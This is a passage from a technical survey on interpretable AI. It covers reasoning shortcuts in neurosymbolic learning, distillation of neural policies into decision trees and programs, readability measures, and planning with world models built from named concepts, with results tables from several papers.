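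When it holds, the concept error is at most a constant times the $k$-th root of the answer error. With two digits, an answer error of 0.01% therefore guarantees only that the concept error is at most about 1% times that constant. The number of training examples needed for a concept error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^k$. The data must also include inputs with repeated values, which the two labelled sums above lacked.

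### Shortcuts as symmetries

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats finding the meanings of concepts as a constraint problem. Each network output is an unknown, the concept names are its possible values, and the rules are the constraints. The intended meanings are one solution, and any other solution is a shortcut. The theory covers only solutions that use each name exactly once, so it leaves out mappings that merge concepts.

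Suppose four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, but the only constraints are that the outer pair and the inner pair each add up to 3. Eight ways of assigning the four numbers to the outputs satisfy both constraints. Swapping 1 and 2, for example, changes neither sum. If swapping two names turns one solution into another, the constraints don't determine the meanings.

Constraints can allow more than one solution even when no two names can be swapped. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each to be one more than the last, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Swapping two names breaks the constraints, but rotating all three doesn't, so the solutions are 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1. Fixing the meaning of one output is enough to prevent the rotation. In the four-output puzzle, fixing one output still leaves two solutions, so someone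 has to fix another.

Takemura and colleagues also show how hard the general problem is. A single alternative solution proves that shortcuts exist and is quick to check. Deciding that there are none is coNP-complete, so the search time probably grows exponentially for the worst rule sets. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest set of fixes is NP-hard.

A practical problem with this approach is that it applies the same relabelling to every output, although one output may be a colour and another a shape. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) padded all the lists of values to the same length on CLE4EVR, a task with two rendered objects. Symmetries then did not account for 90.91% of the pairs of solutions, and which values counted as interchangeable depended on the order of attributes in a configuration file. When Xu let each output have its own relabelling,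 symmetries accounted for every pair, so these alternative solutions are the same failure with the values relabelled.

### How often shortcuts occur

Takemura and colleagues counted possible shortcuts in eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite for this problem, and stopped at 10,000. BDD-OIA has real dashcam images, about twenty concepts and four possible actions. SDD-OIA is its synthetic counterpart.

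| Task | Network outputs | Possible shortcuts | Using each name exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

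The last four rows use only two to eight made-up examples per task, and the full training data would rule out many of these mappings. The counts also don't show how often trained networks learn a shortcut.

Xu measured how often standard networks reach the right answer from misread digits in digit arithmetic, training ten networks per task. This happened 94 times in 40,000 evaluations, always where the product of two digits was 0. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so training cannot correct a misreading of the other. Independent misreadings at the networks' usual rates would have produced about 62 such cases, so chance explains most of them but not all. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, these cases occurred with 7 instead.

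Shortcuts were thus rare when the training data were varied. MNIST-Half is a much harder test, because its training data contain only 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Takemura and Inoue (2026) compared several systems on it in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, and the highest accuracy on the test digits was only 41.1%. Zeros and ones make up 41.2% of those digits, so the best systems seem to have read these two correctly and nearly every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly, as both possible shortcuts would. Other systems scored 19.1% or below 1%. Every mapping that satisfies the four sums reads 0 and 1 correctly, so those systems must have failed in some other way.

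Takemura and Inoue also ran a test, outside rsbench, that distinguishes satisfying a rule from learning a concept. The training data had labels for every digit except 6. The only information about 6s was the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9.

| System | Digits read correctly | Upside-down 6s not read as 9 | 6s recognized |
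|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The first four systems satisfied the rule for at least 93.7% of the 6s while recognizing few or none of them. Two of these systems still had an overall accuracy above 87%, so the failure would be easy to miss without checking the accuracy for each digit.

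Marconato and colleagues report that predictors on BDD-OIA can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still be highly accurate. They also say it is difficult to gauge how common shortcuts are in real applications.

### Finding a shortcut

Designers can look for shortcuts before training. The countrss tool, which comes with rsbench, turns the formula above into a logical problem and estimates the number of solutions. It assumes that the network processes objects separately, because otherwise the problem would be far too large for current solvers. Takemura and colleagues' program instead searches for any alternative solution, which is enough to determine whether shortcuts exist.

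After training, human labels on test images remain the best check. A simpler measure, concept collapse, shows whether the network merges several real concepts into one. It would detect a network that classifies every digit as 0, but not one that consistently swaps 0 and 1.

Without concept labels, one can train several networks to high accuracy and compare the concepts they learn. If the networks disagree, at least one has learned the wrong meanings. Agreement is only weak evidence that the meanings are right, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

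### Remedies and what they cost

For the driving example, one can calculate how many of the 27 mappings each remedy would leave, assuming perfect training and data with every combination:

| Added to ordinary driving | What it requires | Mappings left |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | a second network that recovers the situation from the concepts | 6 |
| Emergency task | correct actions for emergencies | 4 |
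| Pedestrian labels | one extra label per image | 4 |
| Emergency task and reconstruction | both of the above | 2 |
| Labels for both concepts | two extra labels per image | 1 |
| Separate extraction | a separate input for each concept | 1 |

Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy but also takes the most work. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Takemura and colleagues tested a program that fixes the meaning of one output at a time until no shortcuts remain. It had to fix only one or two outputs for the digit tasks, but all 8 for Kandinsky and all 21 for BDD-OIA, so it saved no work where labelling is most laborious. In the results that Marconato and colleagues collected, concept labels prevented all shortcuts on simpler image tasks but not on BDD-OIA.

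A second task can replace labels if it depends on the right distinctions. Marconato and colleagues suggest teaching the digit network products as well as sums. For the images 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, this reduces the possible mappings from 60 to 4, not to the single correct one as they state, because swapping 4 with 5 changes neither the sum nor the product. Teaching the network to judge whether the first digit is larger instead leaves 15 mappings, and only adding both tasks leaves 1.

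Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the image from the concepts the first network assigns. This forces the first network to give different things different concepts, since a 4 and a 5 can't both be redrawn from the same one. It rules out calling every image 0, but it allows consistent swaps, such as calling every 4 a 5 and every 5 a 4. It is also impractical for street scenes, where the second network would have to redraw everything from a few concepts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and Teso (2023) had already discussed the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels.

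Entropy maximization is much less demanding. It adds a term to the training objective that encourages the network to use all combinations of concepts about equally often. This discourages merging, but the most varied concepts are not necessarily the correct ones, and the combinations aren't equally common in real traffic. There is no proof that entropy maximization reduces the number of shortcuts, and it did not prevent all of them on BDD-OIA.

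Prototypes need only a few labelled examples per concept. The network turns each image into a vector and chooses the concept whose labelled examples are closest. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image per digit to choose between mappings that fit the sums equally well. If the concepts form well-separated clusters, a few examples can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling. Digits form such clusters, but images in which "the road is clear" can vary widely, and prototypes failed to prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

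Another option is to add background knowledge about the concepts themselves. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) proposes adding it as a preference during training rather than a strict rule.

### The July 2026 logic-programming method

Takemura and Inoue change how the rules influence training. Each network output stands for one atom in a logic program, and matrix multiplications evaluate all the rules together. Breaking a rule activates an alarm atom, which training pushes towards 0. If the $n$ conditions of a rule have truth values $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the conditions together have the value

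$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_i - (n-1)\Big)$$

Two conditions at 0.9 and 0.8 thus give 0.7, close to the 0.72 that multiplication would give. The researchers argue that tying each output to one atom sends corrections directly to the output that caused an error.

On the original MNIST-Half, the method reached 41.1%, no better than NeurASP. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 raised accuracy to 68.3%, and also adding 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 raised it to 99.5%. But 0 + 2 = 2 already rules out every wrong mapping, so removing shortcuts in theory does not ensure that training finds the correct mapping.

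The printed rules also contain a hint. For a sum of 5, they require a 2 and a 3, although 1 and 4 would also fit. After the first extra sum, NeurASP scored 97.4% with such hints and 41.1% with ordinary arithmetic, so the wording of the rules can matter as much as the method.

In the test with unlabelled 6s, the new method did far better than most other methods, but DeepStochLog recognized more of the 6s. The new method read only 22.3% of the upside-down 6s as 9s, so it still partly avoided the situation where the rule applies. On a different set of handwritten digits, it recognized just 42.4% of the 6s.

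### Networks that express doubt about their concepts

If the remaining shortcuts are impractical to remove, a system can at least indicate which concepts they affect. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) states that the goal is to spread confidence evenly across concepts that the data cannot distinguish. Ordinary neurosymbolic predictors tend to be very confident even about concepts they get wrong.

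One reason neurosymbolic agents learn wrong concepts is that many of them treat concepts as independent. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A pedestrian is crossing at a green light, and the network gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.25, so the probability of "stop" is only 0.75. Training penalizes this, and the network can improve its score by becoming confident in either concept, even the wrong one.

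The bears method avoids this by training several networks and encouraging them to find different shortcuts. One might predict a pedestrian and another a red light. Their average is 0.5 for each concept, which shows the uncertainty, but both networks choose "stop", so the action stays certain. Marconato and colleagues report that 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice and that bears estimates this uncertainty better than other standard methods. People can then label the most uncertain concepts first, which takes fewer labels overall. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model and does as well or better, although both need more computation than an ordinary predictor.

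### Shortcuts in agents

An agent that learns from reward can have the same problem. In one grid world, the agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door, while avoiding lava. It can swap the meanings of "pickaxe" and "gem" without losing any reward, because it still tells the two objects apart. But the swapped concepts would mislead it in a new task that needs only the gem. Elena Umili and colleagues (2024) searched for such ambiguities in temporal rules that are common in reinforcement learning research, and found extremely large numbers of possible shortcuts.

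Agents that also learn their rules have even more ways to behave correctly with wrong concepts, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong concept. Concept labels help these agents less, since a network can learn accurate concepts and still combine them using the wrong rule.

### Are such models interpretable by design?

A shortcut violates Marra and colleagues' condition that symbols mean the same thing in the network and in the rules, but it affects neither the answers nor the logic. The explanations may therefore be false even when the rules are readable. Someone who calls a model interpretable by design needs separate evidence about the concepts. This could be their accuracy on labelled test images, or a proof that only one mapping fits along with evidence that training found that mapping.

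Marconato and colleagues reply that a predictor with a shortcut can be just as good as one without if people only want accurate answers that comply with the rules. This is a fair defence of a car that always drives under the same rule and never has to explain its decisions, but not of the ambulance or of an agent whose explanations people rely on.

More usefully, they point out that some shortcuts matter much less than others. A car that confuses two kinds of obstacle may never need to distinguish them, but one that confuses pedestrians with red lights could kill someone once the rule changes. When the labelling budget is limited, it makes sense to label pedestrians first. With just pedestrians labelled, the network in the two-concept example is wrong only about the colour of the light when a pedestrian is in view.

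## Copying a neural policy into a readable program

The agents described so far used symbols while learning, so people had to supply rules, predicates or labels before or during training. In distillation, a researcher first trains an ordinary neural network (the expert) to act well, and then trains a simpler, readable model (the student), such as a decision tree or a short program, to copy its actions. The student can replace the expert or serve only to describe what it does, and a student that is good for one purpose can be bad for the other.

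### How the copying works

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. It records every state the expert encounters while playing, together with the action the expert chose. A standard classification algorithm then fits the student to these pairs. To build a decision tree, the algorithm repeatedly picks the test that best separates the recorded actions, such as "is the oxygen at most 25?"

The student learns only about states that the expert visits. If the expert in Seaquest always surfaces early, the recording contains no states where the oxygen is nearly gone. A student that surfaces slightly too late will reach such a state with no example to follow.

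DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a method by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell, adds the missing states in a loop:

1. The expert plays, and the algorithm records the states and the expert's actions.
2. The algorithm fits a student to everything recorded so far.
3. The student plays and reaches states of its own, including bad ones.
4. The expert labels these states with the actions it would have taken, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

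In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on simple control tasks and simulated robots. DAgger produced clearly better students.

### Giving more weight to dangerous states

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives each state a weight according to how much a mistake there could cost:

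$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expert's Q-value for action $a$, and $V(s)$ is the total reward it expects if it acts as usual. Suppose the submarine has a full oxygen tank, and its best action is worth 500 and its worst 495, so the weight is 5. With the oxygen almost gone, going up might still be worth 500 but the worst action only 20, so the weight is 480. VIPER picks training examples in proportion to these weights, so it picks the second state 96 times as often, and the tree uses more of its branches to get such states right.

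Bastani and colleagues prove that judging a student by how often it disagrees with the expert can favour the worse student. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a corridor has a large reward just off its left end and a slightly smaller one at its right end. The expert walks left and steps down at one spot to collect the large reward. A student that always goes left agrees with the expert everywhere except at that spot, so it misses the reward and earns nothing. With a limit of 300 steps, its agreement is still 99.7%. A student that always goes right has an agreement of only 0.3%, but earns more than 299 of the possible 300.

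In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, VIPER needed much smaller trees than DAgger to reach the same score:

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The last point made VIPER's tree six times as large. Reading all 769 nodes would be tedious, although a single decision needs only about ten tests if the tree is well balanced. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that software could check for safety, and 769 nodes is small for that purpose. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out a more basic limit, which is that the copy will perform poorly if a tree cannot approximate the expert well.

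### Programs instead of trees

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) proposed searching for policies written in a small programming language, an approach now known as programmatic reinforcement learning. A person first writes a "sketch", a grammar that limits the program's form. The search starts from a program that roughly imitates a neural expert, then tries similar programs, tunes their numerical parameters, and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the expert's. As in DAgger, the expert also supplies actions for states that the program reaches by itself.

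Their main test was a car-racing simulator. The sketch allowed "if" statements that switch between PID controllers, standard formulas that correct an error using its current size, its recent sum and its rate of change. Here is one of the resulting programs for the accelerator, in plainer notation:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
else:                                           target = 0.40
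error = target - engine speed
acceleration = 3.97 * error
             + 0.01 * (sum of recent errors)
             + 48.79 * (previous speed - latest speed)
```

In the last line, "speed" means engine speed. The program uses two of the 29 available sensors. A reader can see that the car aims for a slightly higher engine speed when it is centred, and can suspect that this rarely matters, because track positions run from −1 to 1 and a car is seldom within 0.001 of the middle. The lap times fit that suspicion, since programs without any "if" were only 0.04 seconds slower on the easier of two tracks.

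On the easier track, the program took 61.6 seconds per lap, compared with 54.3 for the neural expert. On the harder track, the program was 45% slower. But on four tracks not used in training, the program always finished, while the neural expert crashed every time. The program also steered much more smoothly. Much of this robustness probably comes from the PID formulas, which engineers have relied on for decades, so it is not clear that readability itself helped.

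The search depended heavily on both the expert and the sketch. Without the expert, it found a program that needed more than two minutes per lap on the easier track and no program that could finish on the harder one. Without the sketch, or without the expert's labels for states the program reached, the search found no program within twelve hours that could complete a lap.

### Replacing the network or describing it

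If the program drives the car, its code is the policy, so a trace through the code is a faithful explanation of each action, even if the network would have acted differently. The network was just a training aid, and only the program's driving performance matters.

If the network keeps control and the program only describes it, the program is a post hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection to such explanations applies. Researchers usually measure such a copy by its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network. If errors are independent, a copy with 95% fidelity has a $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, chance of agreeing with the network for 100 steps in a row. A 50% chance would require a fidelity of about 99.3%.

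In practice, the copy's errors are unlikely to be independent. They may cluster in a few difficult situations, so that in many episodes the program and the neural policy never disagree. That would not help much if the difficult situations are the ones people ask about. Even where the copy chooses the same action, it may do so for a different reason, as in Rudin's reoffending example.

A copy with high fidelity can sometimes replace the network, but fidelity is a poor guide to when. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied a neural agent for LunarLander, a task in which a spacecraft has to land softly between two flags. A decision tree agreed with the network in 78% of states but earned 45.6% of the network's return. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, agreed in 73% of states but earned 198.4% of the network's return. They therefore treat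 return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar problem in models that predict numbers. The paper measures fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that a model accounts for. A small network predicted medical insurance costs with an $R^2$ of 0.87, and a linear formula trained directly on the data reached 0.78. Another linear formula, trained to copy the network, matched the network's predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 on the real costs.

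The size of that last gap is puzzling. If both formulas are ordinary least-squares fits to the same data, a simple linear correction would raise the network itself to about 0.98, which seems too good for insurance costs. Eshbaugh's experiment with Californian house prices is more convincing. The copy fitted the network about equally well ($R^2$ around 0.65) in the middle of the income range and in the top tenth, which the network had not seen in training. But the copy predicted prices worse than the network in the middle and better at the top, a reversal that could not be seen from the fidelity scores.

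A loose copy can also be a good replacement. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, trained a neural controller for a Belgian offshore wind farm. When the farm's output differs from its schedule, the farm earns money if the difference helps balance the grid and pays if it doesn't. The controller must set the output before the price is known. They copied the controller into decision trees and explainable boosting machines. The latter add up one curve per input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, and a person can plot each curve to see what that input contributes.

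| Controller | Fit to the network ($R^2$) | Cost (€ per MW per 15 minutes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 | – |
| Price threshold, common in industry | – | 1.47 | 54% |
| Tree, depth 2 | 0.38 | 1.21 | 62% |
| Tree, depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Boosting machine, all effects | 0.61 | 0.36 | 89% |
| Boosting machine, edited | 0.57 | 0.63 | 80% |
| Boosting machine, edited and value-weighted | 0.57 | 0.58 | 82% |
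| Neural network | – | 0.21 | 93% |

A copy with an $R^2$ of 0.57 describes the network poorly, but it still saves far more than the threshold rule when used as a controller. These results come from simulations with real data from the grid and the farm, and nobody has yet run the copies on actual turbines.

The edited versions contain only effects that an expert could justify to the grid operator. For example, the full model tended to raise output if the farm had already produced more than scheduled in the current quarter-hour. This makes sense if the surplus is deliberate, but it could also come from a bad forecast, and then the farm would be reacting to its own forecasting error. Bruninx and colleagues replaced this effect with one that responds only when the farm is holding back power. Replacing the network with the full readable model reduced savings by 4 percentage points, and removing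 the effects that nobody could justify reduced them by another 9. Giving more weight to profitable decisions, much as VIPER does, recovered about 2 points.

### Measuring readability without people

Comparing readability with performance requires a measure of readability. Emunds and colleagues counted rules and checks for NEXUS, but such counts can't be used to compare a tree with a formula. Kohler and colleagues used computing time and file size instead. They distilled existing expert networks into about 40,000 small policies of four kinds: linear formulas, decision trees, "oblique" trees that test weighted sums of inputs, and small neural networks.

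The two measures are proxies for two kinds of effort that Lipton distinguished. The time a policy takes to compute one action represents the effort of working through one decision by hand, and its size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy.

Before measuring, Kohler and colleagues "unfold" each policy, which means rewriting it as plain Python with every operation spelled out. Without this step, policies of the same kind got nearly the same readability values whatever their size. Their printed example is for MountainCar, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to build up speed by rocking back and forth. With position $p$ and velocity $v$, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

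```
left:    0.969*p - 30.830*v + 0.575
nothing: -0.205*p + 22.592*v - 0.63
right:   -0.763*p + 8.237*v + 0.054
```

At a position of −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, a velocity of 0.01 gives scores of −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. A velocity of −0.01 gives 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. The policy pushes in the direction the car is already moving, as one does to make a swing go higher. A reader can work this out with a calculator, but it isn't obvious from the formulas.

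No people took part in the evaluation. Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures are valid because they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, such as that trees are easier to follow than equations. This is reasonable support, but the measures miss some things that matter to readers. For example, renaming "oxygen" to "x7" throughout a program would make it harder to understand, but it would score as more readable because the file would be smaller.

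### Does readability cost performance?

Kohler and colleagues found that no one type of policy gave the best compromise between reward and readability in every task. In Pong, where the state consists of 20 numbers, the best compromise was a tree, and some fairly readable policies solved the game. In LunarLander, the best compromise was a small neural network, and simplifying policies did not reduce the reward until they became very simple. In Seaquest, where the state consists of 180 numbers, none of the policies solved the game. Kohler and colleagues also used the properties of each task to predict how readable its good policies would be. The number of inputs was the most important property for predicting both computing time and size, by a wide margin for computing time.

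The Seaquest result is limited evidence because only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, and all of those were small. Larger programs might have done better. The small neural networks also failed, which suggests that size was at least part of the problem. Ordinary trees are also limited because each test compares one number with a constant. Checking whether the shark is at the submarine's depth requires comparing two changing numbers, so a tree has to approximate it with many tests, while a logical rule can use a predicate. BlendRL passed the 2,000 points that counted as solving Seaquest, but it had handwritten rules and a neural network for aiming.

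Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed trees of up to 1,024 leaves. These are some of their average rewards:

| Task | Neural expert | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the simpler tasks the trees did about as well as the networks, but on the two running robots they lost roughly half the reward. The tree beat its expert in LunarLander, but that expert was weak, scoring 149 when 200 counts as solving the task. A larger tree may help with the robots. Bastani and colleagues had copied a different HalfCheetah expert into a tree of 9,757 nodes and kept 96% of its reward, but a tree that size is too large for a person to read.

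Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees by removing the branches the agent used least, and undid any cut that lowered the reward too much. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the reward fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126, then rose to 206 with 32. Rewards varied so much between episodes that the dip may be due to chance. The tree with 32 leaves kept 78% of the expert's reward and is small enough for a person to study.

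A copied policy can also match the original's reward but have drawbacks that the reward doesn't measure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari (2026) copied a neural controller for an inverted pendulum into a shallow tree that performed equally well. But the tree had only a fixed set of outputs, so it kept switching abruptly between strong pushes in opposite directions, which could wear out a real motor. Verma's racing program avoided this because its formulas produce smooth outputs.

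Programs do not have to start from a network at all. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, searched directly for programs that schedule jobs on factory machines. At each step, the program chooses among five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as "do the shortest operation first". It decides by checking whether a weighted sum of five quantities, including the share of machines that are free, is above zero. The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best ones known:

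| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Neural network choosing rules | Program choosing rules | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71% | 16.96% | 9.14% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.48% | 13.95% | 5.81% | 0.00% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74% | 7.06% | 1.02% | 3.90% |

The program did much better than a network choosing among the same rules, and it beat the solver on the largest problems. Hu and colleagues explain that a schedule is scored only at the end, which makes it hard to identify the choices that helped when training a network. Their search needs only the final score. But they trained a separate program for every scheduling problem, so these results do not show how well one program would handle new problems. Some neural methods that build whole schedules also did better than the programs on the smaller problems. Hu and colleagues limited their programs to a depth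 of four to keep them readable, but did not test whether factory staff understand them.

These results show that a readable policy doesn't always perform worse than a neural one. Readable policies lose little performance when a few meaningful inputs are enough to choose the action, or when people have already built good formulas or rules of thumb into the language. The loss grows with the number of inputs and the precision the movements require. Rudin's claim that the trade-off between readability and performance is a myth therefore holds for some control tasks, but small policies for Seaquest and running robots are clear exceptions so far.

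### Testing a copied policy on people

Qian and colleagues tested a distilled policy on 50 people. They showed participants states from the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man along with a decision tree copied from a neural agent. Participants answered four questions about which action the tree would choose, while the researchers recorded their accuracy and response times. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high"). The study also included clips of the original agent and the tree playing, so that participants could compare how much they trusted each.

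Qian and colleagues' study gives only limited support to their conclusion that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust. They tested one tree for one game, so participants' answers cannot show whether trees are easier to follow than the regression formulas they also produced. That tree was cut to three levels, but the tree that matched the neural agent's score was the full one. Participants may well have understood a policy that plays worse than the one in the performance results.

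The questions also seem to contain a mistake. As printed, they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree tests feature 13 first, so a participant could not get past the first step. The questions may have been written for an earlier tree.

The features are a bigger problem, because they are 16 outputs of a neural network that processes the screen, and none of them has a known meaning. In one example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the agent takes action 7. A language model turned this into fluent English, but the explanation still referred only to numbered features. Someone can answer questions about this rule perfectly by comparing numbers, without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. The LunarLander trees would have been a better choice for the study, because they test quantities that people already understand, such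 as vertical speed.

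## Planning with a world model written as rules

A decision tree can show that the submarine went up because its oxygen was low, but not what the agent expected to happen next. An agent that plans can also explain what it expected, because it chooses actions by predicting their results with a world model, an internal model of how the environment changes when the agent acts. If people can read the model's states, the predicted future can serve as the explanation, for example "I went left to press the button, because it opens the door to the goal."

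### Explaining an action by its expected result

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, cite an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. They argue that an agent trained in the usual way cannot give such explanations afterwards, because a Q-value is a single number that does not record which future events it came from. In their example, an agent makes two moves, each up or down. It earns 2 for going the same way both times and 1 otherwise. The starting position is worth 2 whether the agent will go up twice or down twice, so this value does not reveal the route.

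The proof considers only one value, so it does not fully support the conclusion. Someone with all the Q-values and a simulator could follow the best action from state to state, except where two actions tie. But a simulation shows what will happen, which may differ from what training led the agent to expect.

Yau and colleagues therefore record the expectation during training. Whenever the algorithm updates a Q-value, it makes a matching update to a "belief map", which holds the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each number by the state's reward and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value. If an action leads to 0.9 expected visits to a state worth 50 and 0.5 to one worth 20, its Q-value is 45 + 10 = 55. The match is guaranteed for tables that start at zero, but not for neural networks. In blackjack, the belief map of a badly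 trained agent showed that it stopped drawing cards too early because it greatly overestimated how often another card would take it over 21.

A belief map does not show the order of events and is readable only if its states are. Blackjack states are card totals, which anyone can understand, but many neural world models represent the future as vectors with no assigned meaning.

A readable predicted future includes side effects as well as the outcomes the agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test for telling them apart. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good with that outcome guaranteed. Suppose an agent presses a button to open a door and passes a plant on the way. If the door were certain to open anyway, skipping the button would be just as good, so the agent intended to open the door. Guaranteeing that the agent passes the plant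 would not make any other route better, so passing the plant is a side effect.

### A world model made of named concepts

In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) built a planner that predicts named concepts instead of unlabelled vectors. They call the design a Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM). Their main test is Two Rooms, a game on a 9 by 15 grid. The agent has to step on a button to open a door, go through to the other room and reach a goal without touching lava. The six concepts are agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door. Each concept has a degree of truth between 0 and 1 in every cell, so a state consists of 810 numbers.

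A neural network called the encoder turns an image into these numbers. A fixed set of rules then predicts the next state from the current one and the agent's action. For a move to the right, the rule amounts to this:

```
the agent will be in this cell if
   it is one cell to the left, and this cell is free
or it is already in this cell, and the next cell is blocked
```

Suppose "agent" is 0.9 true in the cell to the left and "wall" is 0.1 true in this one. If "and" means multiplication, the agent will be in this cell to degree 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. Training changes the encoder but never these rules, so people can read the whole prediction step, though not how the encoder recognizes lava.

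### "Eventually" and "always"

A plan's goal concerns a whole sequence of states, so CGWM expresses it in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Eventually" means that something is true at one or more steps, and "always" means that it is true at every step. *Time to Reason* (2026), by several of the same researchers, extends these operators to degrees of truth. It studies three fuzzy semantics, which are ways of calculating these degrees, and CGWM uses two of them.

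Suppose "at the goal" has truth values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 at three successive steps. The Gödel semantics takes the largest value for "eventually" and the smallest for "always". The product semantics multiplies the three values for "always". For "eventually", it multiplies the degrees to which the agent is not at the goal and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.874.

| Formula | Gödel | Product |
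|---|---|---|
| Eventually at the goal | 0.8 | 0.874 |
| Always at the goal | 0.1 | 0.024 |

The choice of semantics affects what gradient descent can learn. Under the Gödel semantics, only the 0.8 influences "eventually", so the other two steps receive no correction. Under the product semantics, all three values influence it, with gradients of 0.63 for the 0.8, 0.18 for the 0.3 and 0.14 for the 0.1. But the product semantics can also combine many small values into a misleadingly large one. If "at the goal" is 0.05 true at each of forty steps, the product semantics makes "eventually at the goal" 0.87 true, while the Gödel semantics leaves it at 0.05.

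### Learning the concepts without labelling them

In Two Rooms, each recorded attempt has only three labels: whether the agent ever reached the goal, ever stepped on lava and ever opened the door. No label marks which cells contain lava. Training adjusts the encoder so that formulas such as "eventually on lava" match these labels. It also rewards agreement between the state the rules predict and the state the encoder reads from the next image.

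The rest of the information comes from sixteen handwritten constraints. One is that there is always exactly one agent. Another is that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, the cell to its right is either a wall or the door. Failed moves are therefore evidence of where the walls are.

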